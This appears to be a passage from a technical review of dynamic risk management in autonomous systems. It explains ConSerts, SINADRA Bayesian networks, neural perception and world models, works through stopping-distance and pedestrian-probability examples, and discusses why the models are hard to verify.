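# Assuring the self-awareness and context-awareness models used in dynamic risk management

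## What dynamic risk management requires a system to know

In dynamic risk management, an autonomous system assesses and controls its own risk while it operates. In conventional safety engineering, designers set limits in advance that are safe in the worst plausible conditions, such as a maximum speed, a minimum distance or a maximum engine temperature. These limits are easy to check, but they still apply when conditions are good. A vehicle that always behaves as though the road were wet and its brakes worn is slow and may be of little use. Under dynamic risk management, software tightens or relaxes the limits according to the current situation.

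Human operators routinely adjust to risk. A driver slows down in rain and leaves more room when the brakes feel soft. Once automation replaces the driver, something else has to make these adjustments. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich et al., 2024) derives this requirement from a common definition of autonomy, in which a system reaches a given goal on its own and in a way that suits the situation. To do that, the system has to detect the risks in the situation and keep them acceptable.

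To manage risk dynamically, a system needs models of itself and its surroundings. A self-awareness model describes the system's health, capabilities and limits (the term does not imply consciousness). A context-awareness model describes the surroundings and how they may develop. Engineers also call this situational awareness. The term "awareness model" covers any model that a system consults during operation to judge its own condition or its surroundings.

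### Basic terms

Risk combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* takes this definition from a British defence standard. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an accident, such as a loss of brake pressure. For Schneider and colleagues, the risk depends on how likely the hazard is to turn into an accident and how severe that accident could be, and both vary with the situation. Brake failure is the same hazard at walking pace in an empty yard as it is on a motorway, but the risk is much lower in the yard. This variation is the main reason to assess risk during operation.

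The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as road types, weather, times of day and speeds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the European Union, defines it similarly. The regulation also defines risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the domain.

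Verification shows that a model or program meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that the requirements and the model fit the real world and the intended use. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) recounts an incident in which a system passed verification but failed validation. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The two computers that pumped fuel between the tanks compared their condition, and the healthier one drove the outputs. Both had known faults. One fault in the computer that ranked as healthier kept it from putting anything on the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup did not start because the computers' status signals indicated that they had not both failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

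Rushby traces the failure to faulty requirements, so checking the software against its low-level requirements would not have found it. The health ranking, which put the wrong computer first, was in effect a very small self-awareness model.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a critical property holds. An assurance case is a structured, reviewable argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions, and is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. The older practice, certification by compliance with a standard, prescribes the evidence but leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit. According to Rushby, this works well where technology changes slowly, but less well where new systems differ greatly from those the standard's writers had in mind.

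### The control loop and its three tasks

Schneider and colleagues organise dynamic risk management as a repeating loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. The software consults the same set of models, including the awareness models, in all four steps while the machine is running.

Monitoring gathers data from outward-facing sensors, from monitors inside the machine, and from other vehicles, roadside equipment or remote servers. In the analysis step, dynamic risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe harm is in the current situation, given what the system is about to do, and dynamic capability assessment determines what the system can still do safely. In the planning step, dynamic risk control uses both results to set limits on behaviour that keep the system safe and otherwise let it perform as well as it can. The execution step applies those limits, and the loop then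 repeats because the situation has changed.

Suppose dirt covers part of a delivery robot's camera. Capability assessment shows that the robot can still detect a person at 10 metres but not at 30. Risk assessment shows that a school is letting out across the street. Risk control lowers the speed until the robot can stop within 10 metres. At night in a closed warehouse, the same dirt might require no change. One of the main attractions of the scheme is that a machine can keep operating with a fault when the risk is low, where a worst-case rule would have stopped it.

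Capability assessment also covers the machines a system works with. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a round baler that takes over the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two may come from different manufacturers, and the baler's maker cannot know in advance how reliably a given tractor will carry out a command. The tractor therefore has to supply that information when the two connect, so that the baling software can, for example, set a suitable maximum speed.

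The boundary between the two assessments is not always clear. If a vision system's detection is uncertain, designers can treat the uncertainty as a reduced capability or as an increased risk. Schneider and colleagues advise dividing such cases carefully between the assessments. Counting the uncertainty twice would make the machine operate more cautiously than necessary, and omitting it from both assessments would be worse.

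The risk management loop runs alongside the software that does the driving, called the nominal function, which may contain its own safety rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known set of such rules, prescribes safe distances between cars using parameters that engineers fix during development. Human drivers break these rules quite often, so a car that follows them strictly may drive more cautiously than the traffic around it, which does not necessarily make it safer. Schneider and colleagues suggest that dynamic risk management could adjust the parameters to the current risk and the car's current capabilities. In their architecture, the nominal function and the risk management get information about the surroundings from the same perception system, so a perception error can cause errors in both.

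How much information a system needs depends on how much of the safety engineering takes place during operation rather than development. Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation behind much of this work, describes a minimum in *The Story of Resilience, Part 4*. Engineers carry out the whole risk analysis during development and define several permitted configurations, and the system only has to select the one that is valid in the current context. Even this requires the system to identify the context correctly.

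### An illustrative example: stopping distance

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A vehicle travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h). It takes 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

The vehicle travels 12.5 m during the reaction time in either case. Braking adds 39.1 m on the dry road and 78.1 m on the wet one, for totals of about 51.6 m and 90.6 m.

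A fixed worst-case rule requires 90.6 m of clear road ahead at all times. A context-aware rule requires 90.6 m when the vehicle's model classifies the road as wet and 51.6 m, which is 39 m less, when it classifies the road as dry. Where a bend limits the view to 51.6 m, the fixed rule makes the vehicle slow to about 18.4 m/s, while the context-aware rule lets it continue at 25 m/s if the model classifies the road as dry.

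Now suppose that the road is wet and the model classifies it as dry. A stationary obstacle comes into view 51.6 m ahead. The vehicle covers 12.5 m before the brakes act and has 39.1 m left, in which it decelerates at only 4 m/s². Its speed at the obstacle is

√(25² − 2 × 4 × 39.1) ≈ 17.7 m/s,

or about 64 km/h. Half of the original kinetic energy is still there at the moment of impact.

| Actual road | Model's estimate | Clear road kept | Clear road needed | Result |
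|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 51.6 m | 51.6 m | Stops in time |
| Dry | Wet | 90.6 m | 51.6 m | Stops with 39 m to spare |
| Wet | Wet | 90.6 m | 90.6 m | Stops in time |
| Wet | Dry | 51.6 m | 90.6 m | Hits the obstacle at 17.7 m/s |

If the model mistakes a dry road for a wet one, the vehicle leaves more distance than it needs, which is no worse than under the fixed rule. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the vehicle can kill someone in a collision that the fixed rule would have prevented. Classifying the road surface therefore becomes safety-critical, and the error rate directly affects the risk. If the road is wet for 1,000 hours out of 10,000, and the model misses one wet hour in a hundred, the vehicle drives for 10 hours with too little room. A model that makes no other mistakes is right 99.9% of the time, but that figure doesn't show that all of its errors are the dangerous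 kind.

Braking deceleration depends on the vehicle as well as the road. Worn brakes on dry asphalt could also cut it from 8 to 4 m/s². The arithmetic would be the same, but the error would lie in the self-awareness model.

The fixed rule also relies on an assumption, since its 90.6 m is enough only if the road is never worse than wet. On ice, with a deceleration of perhaps 2 m/s², the vehicle would need almost 169 m. Designers usually exclude ice from the operational design domain, but then something has to detect it. A fixed rule therefore also needs some knowledge of the surroundings, though much less of it, and only at the edge of the domain.

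One obvious way to limit the danger is to assume the worst case whenever the model's output is uncertain. Adler and Feth, writing about industrial machines, argue that safety requires worst-case assumptions to compensate for any uncertainty in dynamic risk management, although this significantly limits performance. This approach also works only when the software detects the uncertainty, so it doesn't catch a wrong estimate made with high confidence. The other obvious way, which Schneider and colleagues recommend, is to put a simple, conventionally engineered layer of defence behind the complex models and make that layer responsible for safety. In the stopping example, if this layer always enforces 90.6 m, the gain from allowing a shorter distance on dry roads is lost. If it accepts 51.6 m on a road classified as dry, it still relies on the classification, which then needs assurance as strong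 as the layer itself.

European law already requires both kinds of awareness, although it does not prescribe dynamic risk management. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a driverless vehicle must adapt its behaviour to safety risks and respond to conditions such as rain and snow, for example by slowing down. It must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept these requirements when it added rules that open the way to automated valet parking in unlimited production. A United Nations forum adopted global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that these rules take a safety-case approach,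 so the manufacturer must argue that the risk is acceptable.

### Origins of the idea

An early case for runtime assurance came from aviation. In 2008 John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, observed that conventional assurance had become good enough that accidents seldom happened in conditions designers had anticipated. Attention was turning to unanticipated conditions, such as flight with major structural damage. Software that tries to keep control in such conditions has to adapt, and nobody can examine every adaptation beforehand. His paper *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* concludes that if adaptation moves to runtime, some of the assurance and verification should move there too.

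Rushby treats an assurance argument as a theorem: if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, then design *S* satisfies requirement *R*. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, monitors can check some of them during operation. In the stopping example, "the road is dry" is one such assumption. Rushby also describes an incident in which the assumption could not feasibly have been monitored directly. On 1 August 2005, near Perth in Australia, a unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot of a Boeing 777 restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart procedure assumed at most one faulty accelerometer, but it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

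A year later, Kurd and colleagues at the universities of York and Oxford used the name "Dynamic Risk Management" for a scheme to control jet engines. The hazard was surge, a violent instability of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers keep a margin from the surge line, 6.6% under expected conditions in the group's example. But if the aircraft is about to collide with something, the pilot needs all the available thrust, so the margin is lowered to 1%. This accepts more risk to the engine in order to reduce a greater risk to the aircraft. It is a stronger argument for dynamic limits than the one from performance, because here a fixed limit could contribute to the accident.

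In the same paper, Kurd and colleagues warned that faulty or delayed sensor readings can misrepresent the risk and trigger unnecessary or incorrect action. Failures in the predictive model can produce invalid plans and introduce new risks, and even tiny changes in the engine can significantly affect the model's accuracy. The researchers did not think measured performance alone was sufficient evidence for certification, although it made up most of the evidence for comparable schemes in other fields. They also limited their claim to conditions that are unexpected but not unknown, such as an overheated turbine blade, which engineers can imagine in advance.

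The idea in its present form comes largely from Fraunhofer's institutes. Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018), in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, combined monitoring, on-board safety models, planning and self-adaptation in one framework and illustrated it with a single car. They were responding to the uncertainty introduced by automation, cooperation between systems and artificial intelligence, for which established safety methods were poorly suited. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, added that static methods alone would require worst-case assumptions so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey of software that reconfigures itself during operation, finds that such systems still rarely factor estimated risk into their decisions.

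In 2020, Rasmus Adler of Fraunhofer's institute for software engineering wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it was still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its current situation well enough to manage all risks. In the stopping example, covering all risks requires a model that represents everything that matters, and a model with only the values "dry" and "wet" cannot represent ice or spilled oil. The model can also need to be surprisingly accurate. If it assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the true value is 7.6 m/s², an error of about 5%, the vehicle needs 2 m more than it has to stop and hits the obstacle at 5.6 m/s. The system must also understand its situation in combinations of road, weather and wear that nobody tested.

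## How models of the system and its surroundings estimate risk

The awareness model in the stopping example has only two possible outputs, "dry" and "wet". Real awareness models range from a few Boolean rules that an engineer can check by hand to neural networks with millions of learned parameters. Schneider and colleagues point out that any form of dynamic risk assessment requires deciding which features of the situation to observe, how to project them into the future and how to rate the risk of the projected situation. Engineers decide all of this themselves in simple models but leave much of it to be learned from data in complex ones.

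### Conditional Safety Certificates

An ordinary safety certificate covers a product under fixed conditions. A Conditional Safety Certificate, or ConSert, lists several guarantees, each with its own conditions, and software checks those conditions during operation. Schneider and Trapp showed how to specify such certificates and convert them into models that a machine can evaluate.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a handbook on the method, defines a guarantee as a safety property that one system offers to others, such as a maximum speed error, and a demand as a property that a system needs from another. Runtime evidence is a fact that the system establishes for itself, usually from a sensor, though a person can also supply it by confirming that the installation meets a certain norm. Boolean AND and OR gates connect the demands and evidence to each guarantee, so each input is either true or false,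 and the output is the set of guarantees that currently hold.

Schneider and colleagues apply this to the round baler that controls a tractor's speed and steering. They assume an industry agreement that makes the baler's manufacturer responsible for the whole combination while the baler is in control. The manufacturer's engineers start from hazards such as unwanted acceleration. They handle causes inside the baler by conventional means, and specify demands and runtime evidence for causes in the tractor or in other makers' sensors. Once the farmer has connected the machines, evaluation runs from the lowest component upward. The tractor's software checks its own evidence, determines which guarantees hold and sends them to the baler. The baler's software compares them with its demands and determines the guarantees for the combination. A tight bound on the tractor's speed error might permit full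 working speed and a looser one a lower speed, while having no bound would rule out automatic driving.

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, developed a ConSert with actual numbers for two trucks that save fuel by driving close together. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the follower's speed. The follower must keep at least the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribes:

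*d* = *v t* + *a t*² / 2 + (*v* + *a t*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*)

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the follower and the leader, *t* is the follower's reaction time, and *a* is its highest possible acceleration during that time. The follower brakes at *b* or harder, and the leader at no more than *c*. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

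For each variable, engineers can assume the worst value or have the trucks measure the real one. The leading truck determines its speed from its wheel sensors and also from its engine speed. The follower monitors the delay of the radio link and the health of its own speed measurement. If the delay is below 300 milliseconds and the follower's own measurement is healthy, the outcome depends on the leader:

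| Leader's healthy speed sources | Leader's guarantee | Follower's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and engine | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high | Safe at a small distance |
| Engine only | Reported speed at most 4 km/h too high | Safe at a larger distance |
| Neither | None | No platooning |

At 80 km/h, with a leader that brakes at up to 9.81 m/s², the formula overestimates the leader's braking distance by 1.2 m if the reported speed is 2 km/h too high, and by 2.5 m if it is 4 km/h too high. The follower has to add this length to the gap. Losing the wheel sensors therefore adds a little over a metre to the gap, whereas a design with only one permitted configuration would have to end the platoon. The radio delay has a larger effect, since the follower travels 6.7 m in 300 milliseconds.

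Reich and colleagues derive this ConSert from a Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable assurance case for a particular system or component. During development, the identity contains the hazard analysis, the fault trees and the argument that connects them to the safety claim. The version on board the truck keeps only the guarantees, the demands, the evidence to monitor and the logic that connects them. A measured value that replaces a worst-case assumption must also have the integrity that the hazard requires. For the two trucks, this is the highest level in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262.

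Before two systems cooperate, software checks that their certificates are compatible. A guarantee of at most 2 km/h satisfies a demand for at most 4 km/h, but a guarantee of at most 4 km/h does not satisfy a demand for at most 2 km/h. During operation, as Fraunhofer IESE explains, each system's monitor takes a majority vote over its most recent samples. With three samples, a single bad reading has no effect, but a real failure must appear in two samples before the guarantee lapses. The monitor's code has about 150 fixed lines plus 10 for each element of the certificate, so a reviewer can read all of it.

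The code can be short because experts have done most of the reasoning beforehand. They have to foresee each variant and check the argument for it. The Boolean form also discards information, since it treats a radio delay of 299 milliseconds the same as one of 50 milliseconds. Schneider and colleagues suggest extending the logic to calculate with probabilities.

### How a vehicle monitors its own condition

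One line in a ConSert is "wheel-speed measurement healthy". The vehicle establishes whether this is true through platform self-awareness, in which it monitors its own computers, programs, sensors and actuators.

A watchdog timer restarts a program that has stopped responding, and error-correcting memory detects flipped bits. Other monitors record whether each program finishes by its deadline, since a correct braking command is of little use if it arrives late. Software checks that sensor values are physically possible, change at a plausible rate and agree with those from other sensors. It also compares each actuator's response with the command it received.

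Many of these checks compare a measurement with the value a simple model predicts. In the leading truck, engine speed and gear ratio predict how fast the wheels should turn. If the wheel sensors give 80 km/h and the engine calculation gives 60, at least one of them is wrong, but two sources aren't enough to tell which. The two can also agree and both be wrong, as when the driven wheels spin on ice and both sources give a speed higher than the truck's. Engineers therefore prefer sources that work on different physical principles and are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

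Capability assessment has to detect faults and also determine what the vehicle can still do. If a command for 3 m/s² of braking produces only 2.7, software might reduce its estimate of the maximum by the same 10%, from 8 to 7.2 m/s². In the stopping example, this increases the estimated distance needed from 51.6 m to 55.9 m. But this assumes the loss is proportional, and gentle braking gives little information about the maximum, because tyres on a wet road may grip at 3 m/s² and slide at 5.

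Internal risk factors include limitations as well as breakdowns. For example, a short-range camera can work as designed and still be inadequate at high speed. According to Schneider and colleagues, the main difficulty is detecting all the relevant errors and then preserving as much of the vehicle's function as possible.

A change in the available equipment can require a different risk model. *A Dynamic Risk Assessment Approach For Cooperative Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Leite Júnior, 2021) describes a system that estimates the risk of overdose from drug pumps that let patients request extra doses. Alarms with fixed thresholds for a few vital signs measure this risk poorly. The system uses one of several Bayesian networks, depending on whether a respiration monitor, a pulse oximeter or both are present. The networks also account for the patient's history and other treatment.

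### SINADRA and the use of Bayesian networks

Many risk measures for driving use only positions and speeds. Time-to-collision, for example, is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they approach each other. If one car follows another at the same speed, the time-to-collision is infinite, even when a pedestrian is about to step in front of the lead car. An attentive driver in the following car would notice the pedestrian and slow down.

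Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, set out to imitate this kind of reasoning. The name stands for Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source software with four steps, which they demonstrated in a driving simulator:

1. The software assigns the scene to a situation class, such as following another car towards a pedestrian crossing.
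2. A Bayesian network estimates what the other road users intend to do, based on causes that come before a change in behaviour.
3. The software converts these intentions into a distribution of possible trajectories.
4. It estimates the risk from that distribution.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) defines a Bayesian network as a directed acyclic graph with a conditional probability distribution for each node. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads back to its start.

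### A worked example: the pedestrian at the crossing

The network in this example uses invented numbers. Its three variables are whether a pedestrian is near a crossing, whether the detector in the following car reports a pedestrian, and whether the car ahead brakes. Arrows run from the pedestrian to the detector and from the pedestrian to the braking. No arrow connects the detector and the braking, because the driver ahead reacts to the pedestrian and does not know about the detector.

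| | Pedestrian near | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any detector output | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability that the detector reports one | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the car ahead brakes | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Without any detector output, the probability of braking is

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.058.

Now the detector reports a pedestrian. This happens in two ways, as a correct detection or as a false alarm, with a total probability of

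0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.090 + 0.045 = 0.135.

The probability that a pedestrian is really there is the share of correct detections in that total, 0.090 / 0.135 ≈ 0.667. Braking then has the probability

0.667 × 0.40 + 0.333 × 0.02 ≈ 0.273.

If the detector reports nothing, it has either missed a pedestrian or correctly found none:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.010 + 0.855 = 0.865.

The probability that a pedestrian is near falls to 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012, and the probability of braking to

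0.012 × 0.40 + 0.988 × 0.02 ≈ 0.024.

A detection thus makes braking more than four times as likely as it was before the detector's output was known, although one detection in three is a false alarm. After no detection, the probability of braking is 0.024, and about four fifths of that comes from cars that brake for some reason other than a pedestrian. Engineers therefore need to know the rate of such braking more precisely than the detector's miss rate. If the detector misses 30% of pedestrians instead of 10%, the probability rises from 0.024 to 0.033. If cars brake without a pedestrian 4% of the time instead of 2%, it rises to 0.044.

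The initial probability of a pedestrian also depends on the situation class. Near a school at closing time, it might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. The same calculation then gives a braking probability of 0.356 after a detection and 0.036 after no detection.

To get from intention to risk, assume that one braking manoeuvre in five is too sudden for the following car to handle at its current distance without emergency braking. The probability of such a conflict is then 0.273 × 0.2 ≈ 0.055 after a detection and 0.024 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005 after none. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a controller that takes behaviour probabilities from SINADRA and plans so that the chance of violating a safety constraint stays below a chosen limit. With a 1% limit, the car in the example could keep its current distance if there was no detection but would have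 to drop back if there was one. The safety of the whole system depends on an emergency braking assistant, which handles the violations that still occur.

### Adding time and further observations

A pedestrian doesn't vanish because the detector misses one image. A dynamic Bayesian network represents this by linking each variable to its value at the previous moment. Say that a pedestrian who is near the crossing is still there at the next step with probability 0.95, and that a new one arrives with probability 0.02. After a detection, the probability of a pedestrian at the next step is

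0.667 × 0.95 + 0.333 × 0.02 = 0.640.

If the detector then reports nothing, the probability falls to

0.640 × 0.10 / (0.640 × 0.10 + 0.360 × 0.95) ≈ 0.158.

The network without memory gave 0.012. The probability of braking is now about 0.080 instead of 0.024. One missed image still cancels most of the warning, but the estimate stays above its value of 0.058 before any detector output.

*Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) applies a dynamic Bayesian network to cars that cut in from another lane, and updates it ten times a second. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) includes in its risk estimate whether the driver and the pedestrian are aware of each other, since two people on a collision course are in less danger if one of them has noticed the other.

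Repeated observations can also lead to overconfidence when their errors are related. Two detections in a row raise the probability of a pedestrian from 0.667 to 0.973 if their errors are independent. But if a life-size advertisement caused a false alarm in one image, it will probably cause another in the next, so the second detection adds almost no information. A network that omits this dependence will estimate far too high a probability. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly warns that a shared cause of failure can make redundant components much less effective as a safeguard.

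Engineers can build a Bayesian network entirely from expert knowledge or estimate part of it from data. Reich and Trapp outlined a process for building and assuring the networks during development. According to Schneider and colleagues, later work on SINADRA added machine learning to that process. *ReSonAte* (2021) starts from bow-tie diagrams, which connect the causes of a hazard to its consequences through barriers, and measures the conditional probabilities in simulation. With either approach, an engineer can see what each variable means and question individual numbers.

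### Neural perception and learned prediction

The pedestrian detector is usually a neural network, because people's clothes, postures and lighting vary so much that engineers find it hard to specify by hand what a person looks like in a camera image. Instead, they collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until its output matches the marks as closely as possible. In operation, the network takes an image and returns a location, a label such as "pedestrian" and a score for each object.

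A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the label is right nine times out of ten. The 90% detection rate in the pedestrian example would be an average over test images. If the rate drops to 50% in fog, the probability that a pedestrian is near when none is detected is 0.055, almost five times the 0.012 that the network calculates from the average rate. The network's Bayesian arithmetic is correct, but the detection rate it uses is wrong for fog.

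An uncertainty wrapper is an additional model around the detector that estimates, from conditions such as fog, how likely the current output is to be wrong. Schneider and colleagues report that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would react too frequently, and that combining estimates from successive moments can help. Another method measures how much the current input differs from the training data. The output is less trustworthy when an image is unlike anything in the training set, although the detector can also make errors on familiar-looking images.

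Learned models can also predict motion. *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians and converts them into risk fields, which are maps of danger for the present and several future intervals. The planner chooses a trajectory from the fields alone, without perception data. This simplifies planning, but the planner can't avoid a pedestrian whom the fields omit.

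*BLInD* (2026) predicts the movement of the driver's own car from its recent motion alone, without cameras or maps. It outputs a set of plausible trajectories with their probabilities. An emergency braking system can trigger when one, some or all of these trajectories lead to a collision. Triggering on any single one gives the earliest warning but presumably the most false alarms. *LADRI* (2024) learns a risk indicator from data instead of calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, as SINADRA does. Engineers then don't have to write the network, but they also lose the table of probabilities that they could have checked.

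### World models

A detector describes what is there now. A world model, in the sense that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, use the term, predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action. It is a learned model, and it works in two stages. An encoder first compresses the history *h* of observations and past actions into an internal state *z*:

*z*ₜ = *e*(*h*ₜ)

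The model then predicts a probability distribution for the next state, given the current state and an action *a*:

*p*(*z*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ, *c*ₜ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model can also predict the next observation *o*, a reward *r* for progress on the task and a cost *c* for danger. A planner can simulate a sequence of actions by feeding each predicted state back into the model. The car at the crossing could simulate keeping its current speed and slowing down over the next few seconds, then choose the sequence with the better combination of progress and predicted danger. The pedestrian network can't make this comparison because none of its variables represents what the following car does.

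World models differ in how much of their predictions people can inspect. OccWorld predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied, and an engineer can compare that prediction with what happened. Genie generates video that responds to actions. People can easily inspect the video, but it may look realistic and still show physically wrong behaviour. Dreamer learns behaviour in a compressed state that people may not be able to interpret. MuZero predicts only what its search for good actions requires, including rewards and the value of a position, and doesn't reconstruct the scene.

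Compression can remove information that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. A delivery robot might earn the same reward for passing a parked van whether or not a child has just walked behind the van. If the training objective rewards only fast delivery, the robot's internal state need not record the child's presence.

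Errors also grow during simulation, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step overestimates the distance to the car ahead by 1%, the predicted distance is 64% too long after 50 steps. Planning can make this worse, because a planner that compares many possible actions tends to select those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The errors in the chosen plan are therefore larger than the model's average error.

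Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of world models. First, a planner can consult one during operation, which makes it an awareness model. Second, developers can use one to train a control program on simulated experience. The trained program may run without the world model but can retain its biases. Third, a world model can generate test situations or rank the behaviour of another system. The quality of these results depends on how well the model covers real conditions and how independent it is of the system under test. By 2026 researchers had used world models on physical robots, in traffic prediction and in interactive simulation. Wang and colleagues caution that this growth in capability does not by itself show that the models have become safer.

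### What engineers write and what data determine

| Model | What engineers decide | What data determine |
|---|---|---|
| ConSert | Guarantees, conditions, thresholds and logic | Only which conditions hold at the moment |
| Platform monitor | Expected behaviour and permitted deviation | Current readings, and often the calibration of the limits |
| Bayesian network in SINADRA | Situation classes, variables and usually the arrows | Some or all of the probabilities |
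| Neural detector | Categories, training images and network design | Which visual features lead to a detection |
| World model | Training objective, inputs and network design | The internal state and how it changes with each action |

A mistake in a ConSert is a wrong line that a reviewer can find and correct. A wrong probability in a Bayesian network is harder to notice, but it still describes something in the world, such as how often cars brake when a pedestrian is near. In a neural detector or a world model, an error may be spread over many parameters that have no individual meaning. Engineers can retrain the model on changed data, but they can't be sure that this will correct the error without causing others.

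A vehicle usually combines several of these models, so the whole can be harder to check than its simplest model. For example, a ConSert might permit a higher speed if no pedestrian is within 30 metres. The rule takes a few lines of code, but a neural network determines whether the condition is met.

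## Why complex models are hard to verify

To verify an awareness model, engineers must compare its output with a requirement across the situations it will meet, and the evidence must remain valid once the system is in service. Five obstacles make this hard for complex models: the number of situations, the lack of a complete requirement, dependence on perception, causes of error that several components share, and changes after testing.

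Ordinary measures of test quality help little with complex models. One such measure, code coverage, is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. The program that evaluates a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so testing it with a single image brings coverage close to 100% but shows almost nothing about the millions of learned parameters. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) concludes that verification must cover the models as well as the software that uses them, and that models need counterparts to code coverage, complexity metrics and coding standards.

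### The number of situations

Suppose a risk model uses 20 factors, such as light, rain and brake wear, and each factor has three possible values. The factors can combine in 3²⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion. Simulating every combination at one per second would take about 110 years, and adding another factor would triple that time.

A model that covers a large number of situations can still be verified if engineers know how its output changes between the points they test. The stopping-distance formula, for example, covers infinitely many speeds, but the distance always grows with speed and shrinks with better grip. An engineer who has checked the highest speed on the most slippery road has therefore covered every easier case.

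*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes why neural networks are hard to verify. A network can have trillions of interacting parameters, far more than a person can follow, so engineers can't examine its structure as they would a conventional design. It can also approximate almost any relation between input and output, however irregular. This is its main strength, but it also means that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. Correct detections in two similar images therefore don't guarantee a correct detection in an image that lies between them. Engineers can't test every possible image either, since even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

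A Bayesian network has far fewer numbers, and each of them means something, but their number grows quickly as variables gain parents. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it (*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, 2025). A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. Estimating one probability to within five percentage points takes roughly 400 observations, so the whole table takes about 410,000, even if all the combinations are equally common. Some are so rare that they never appear in the data. Experts can supply the missing probabilities, but few people could say how the chance of braking changes between two combinations that differ in only one value.

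Engineers often avoid this work by assuming a rule. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) converts the logic gates of a fault tree into probability tables, so the gate determines every entry. Another common rule treats each parent as an independent cause and needs only about ten numbers instead of 1,024. The table is easy to review because the engineers have assumed that no two factors make each other worse. That assumption fails for rain and low sun, because glare from a wet road can blind a camera that works in either condition alone.

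A smaller learned model isn't a general solution, because the difficulty of the task limits how small the model can be. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, argue that a model's complexity has to match its task's. A network that is too simple for object detection ignores relevant features, while one that is too complex for an easy task fits irrelevant noise.

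### The lack of a complete requirement

Established safety standards treat a malfunction as a deviation from a well-defined specification. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) points out that a complete specification is not feasible for a complex autonomous system. Engineers can check whether the brakes respond within half a second, but they cannot directly measure whether a vehicle understands the situation well enough to drive safely.

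The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend and what the specification states. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) traces it to unpredictable surroundings, to the complexity of the system and its interactions, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines that lack human understanding of the context. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A human driver needs no further instructions and fills in the details on the way, but the developers of an autonomous car have to plan for those details beforehand.

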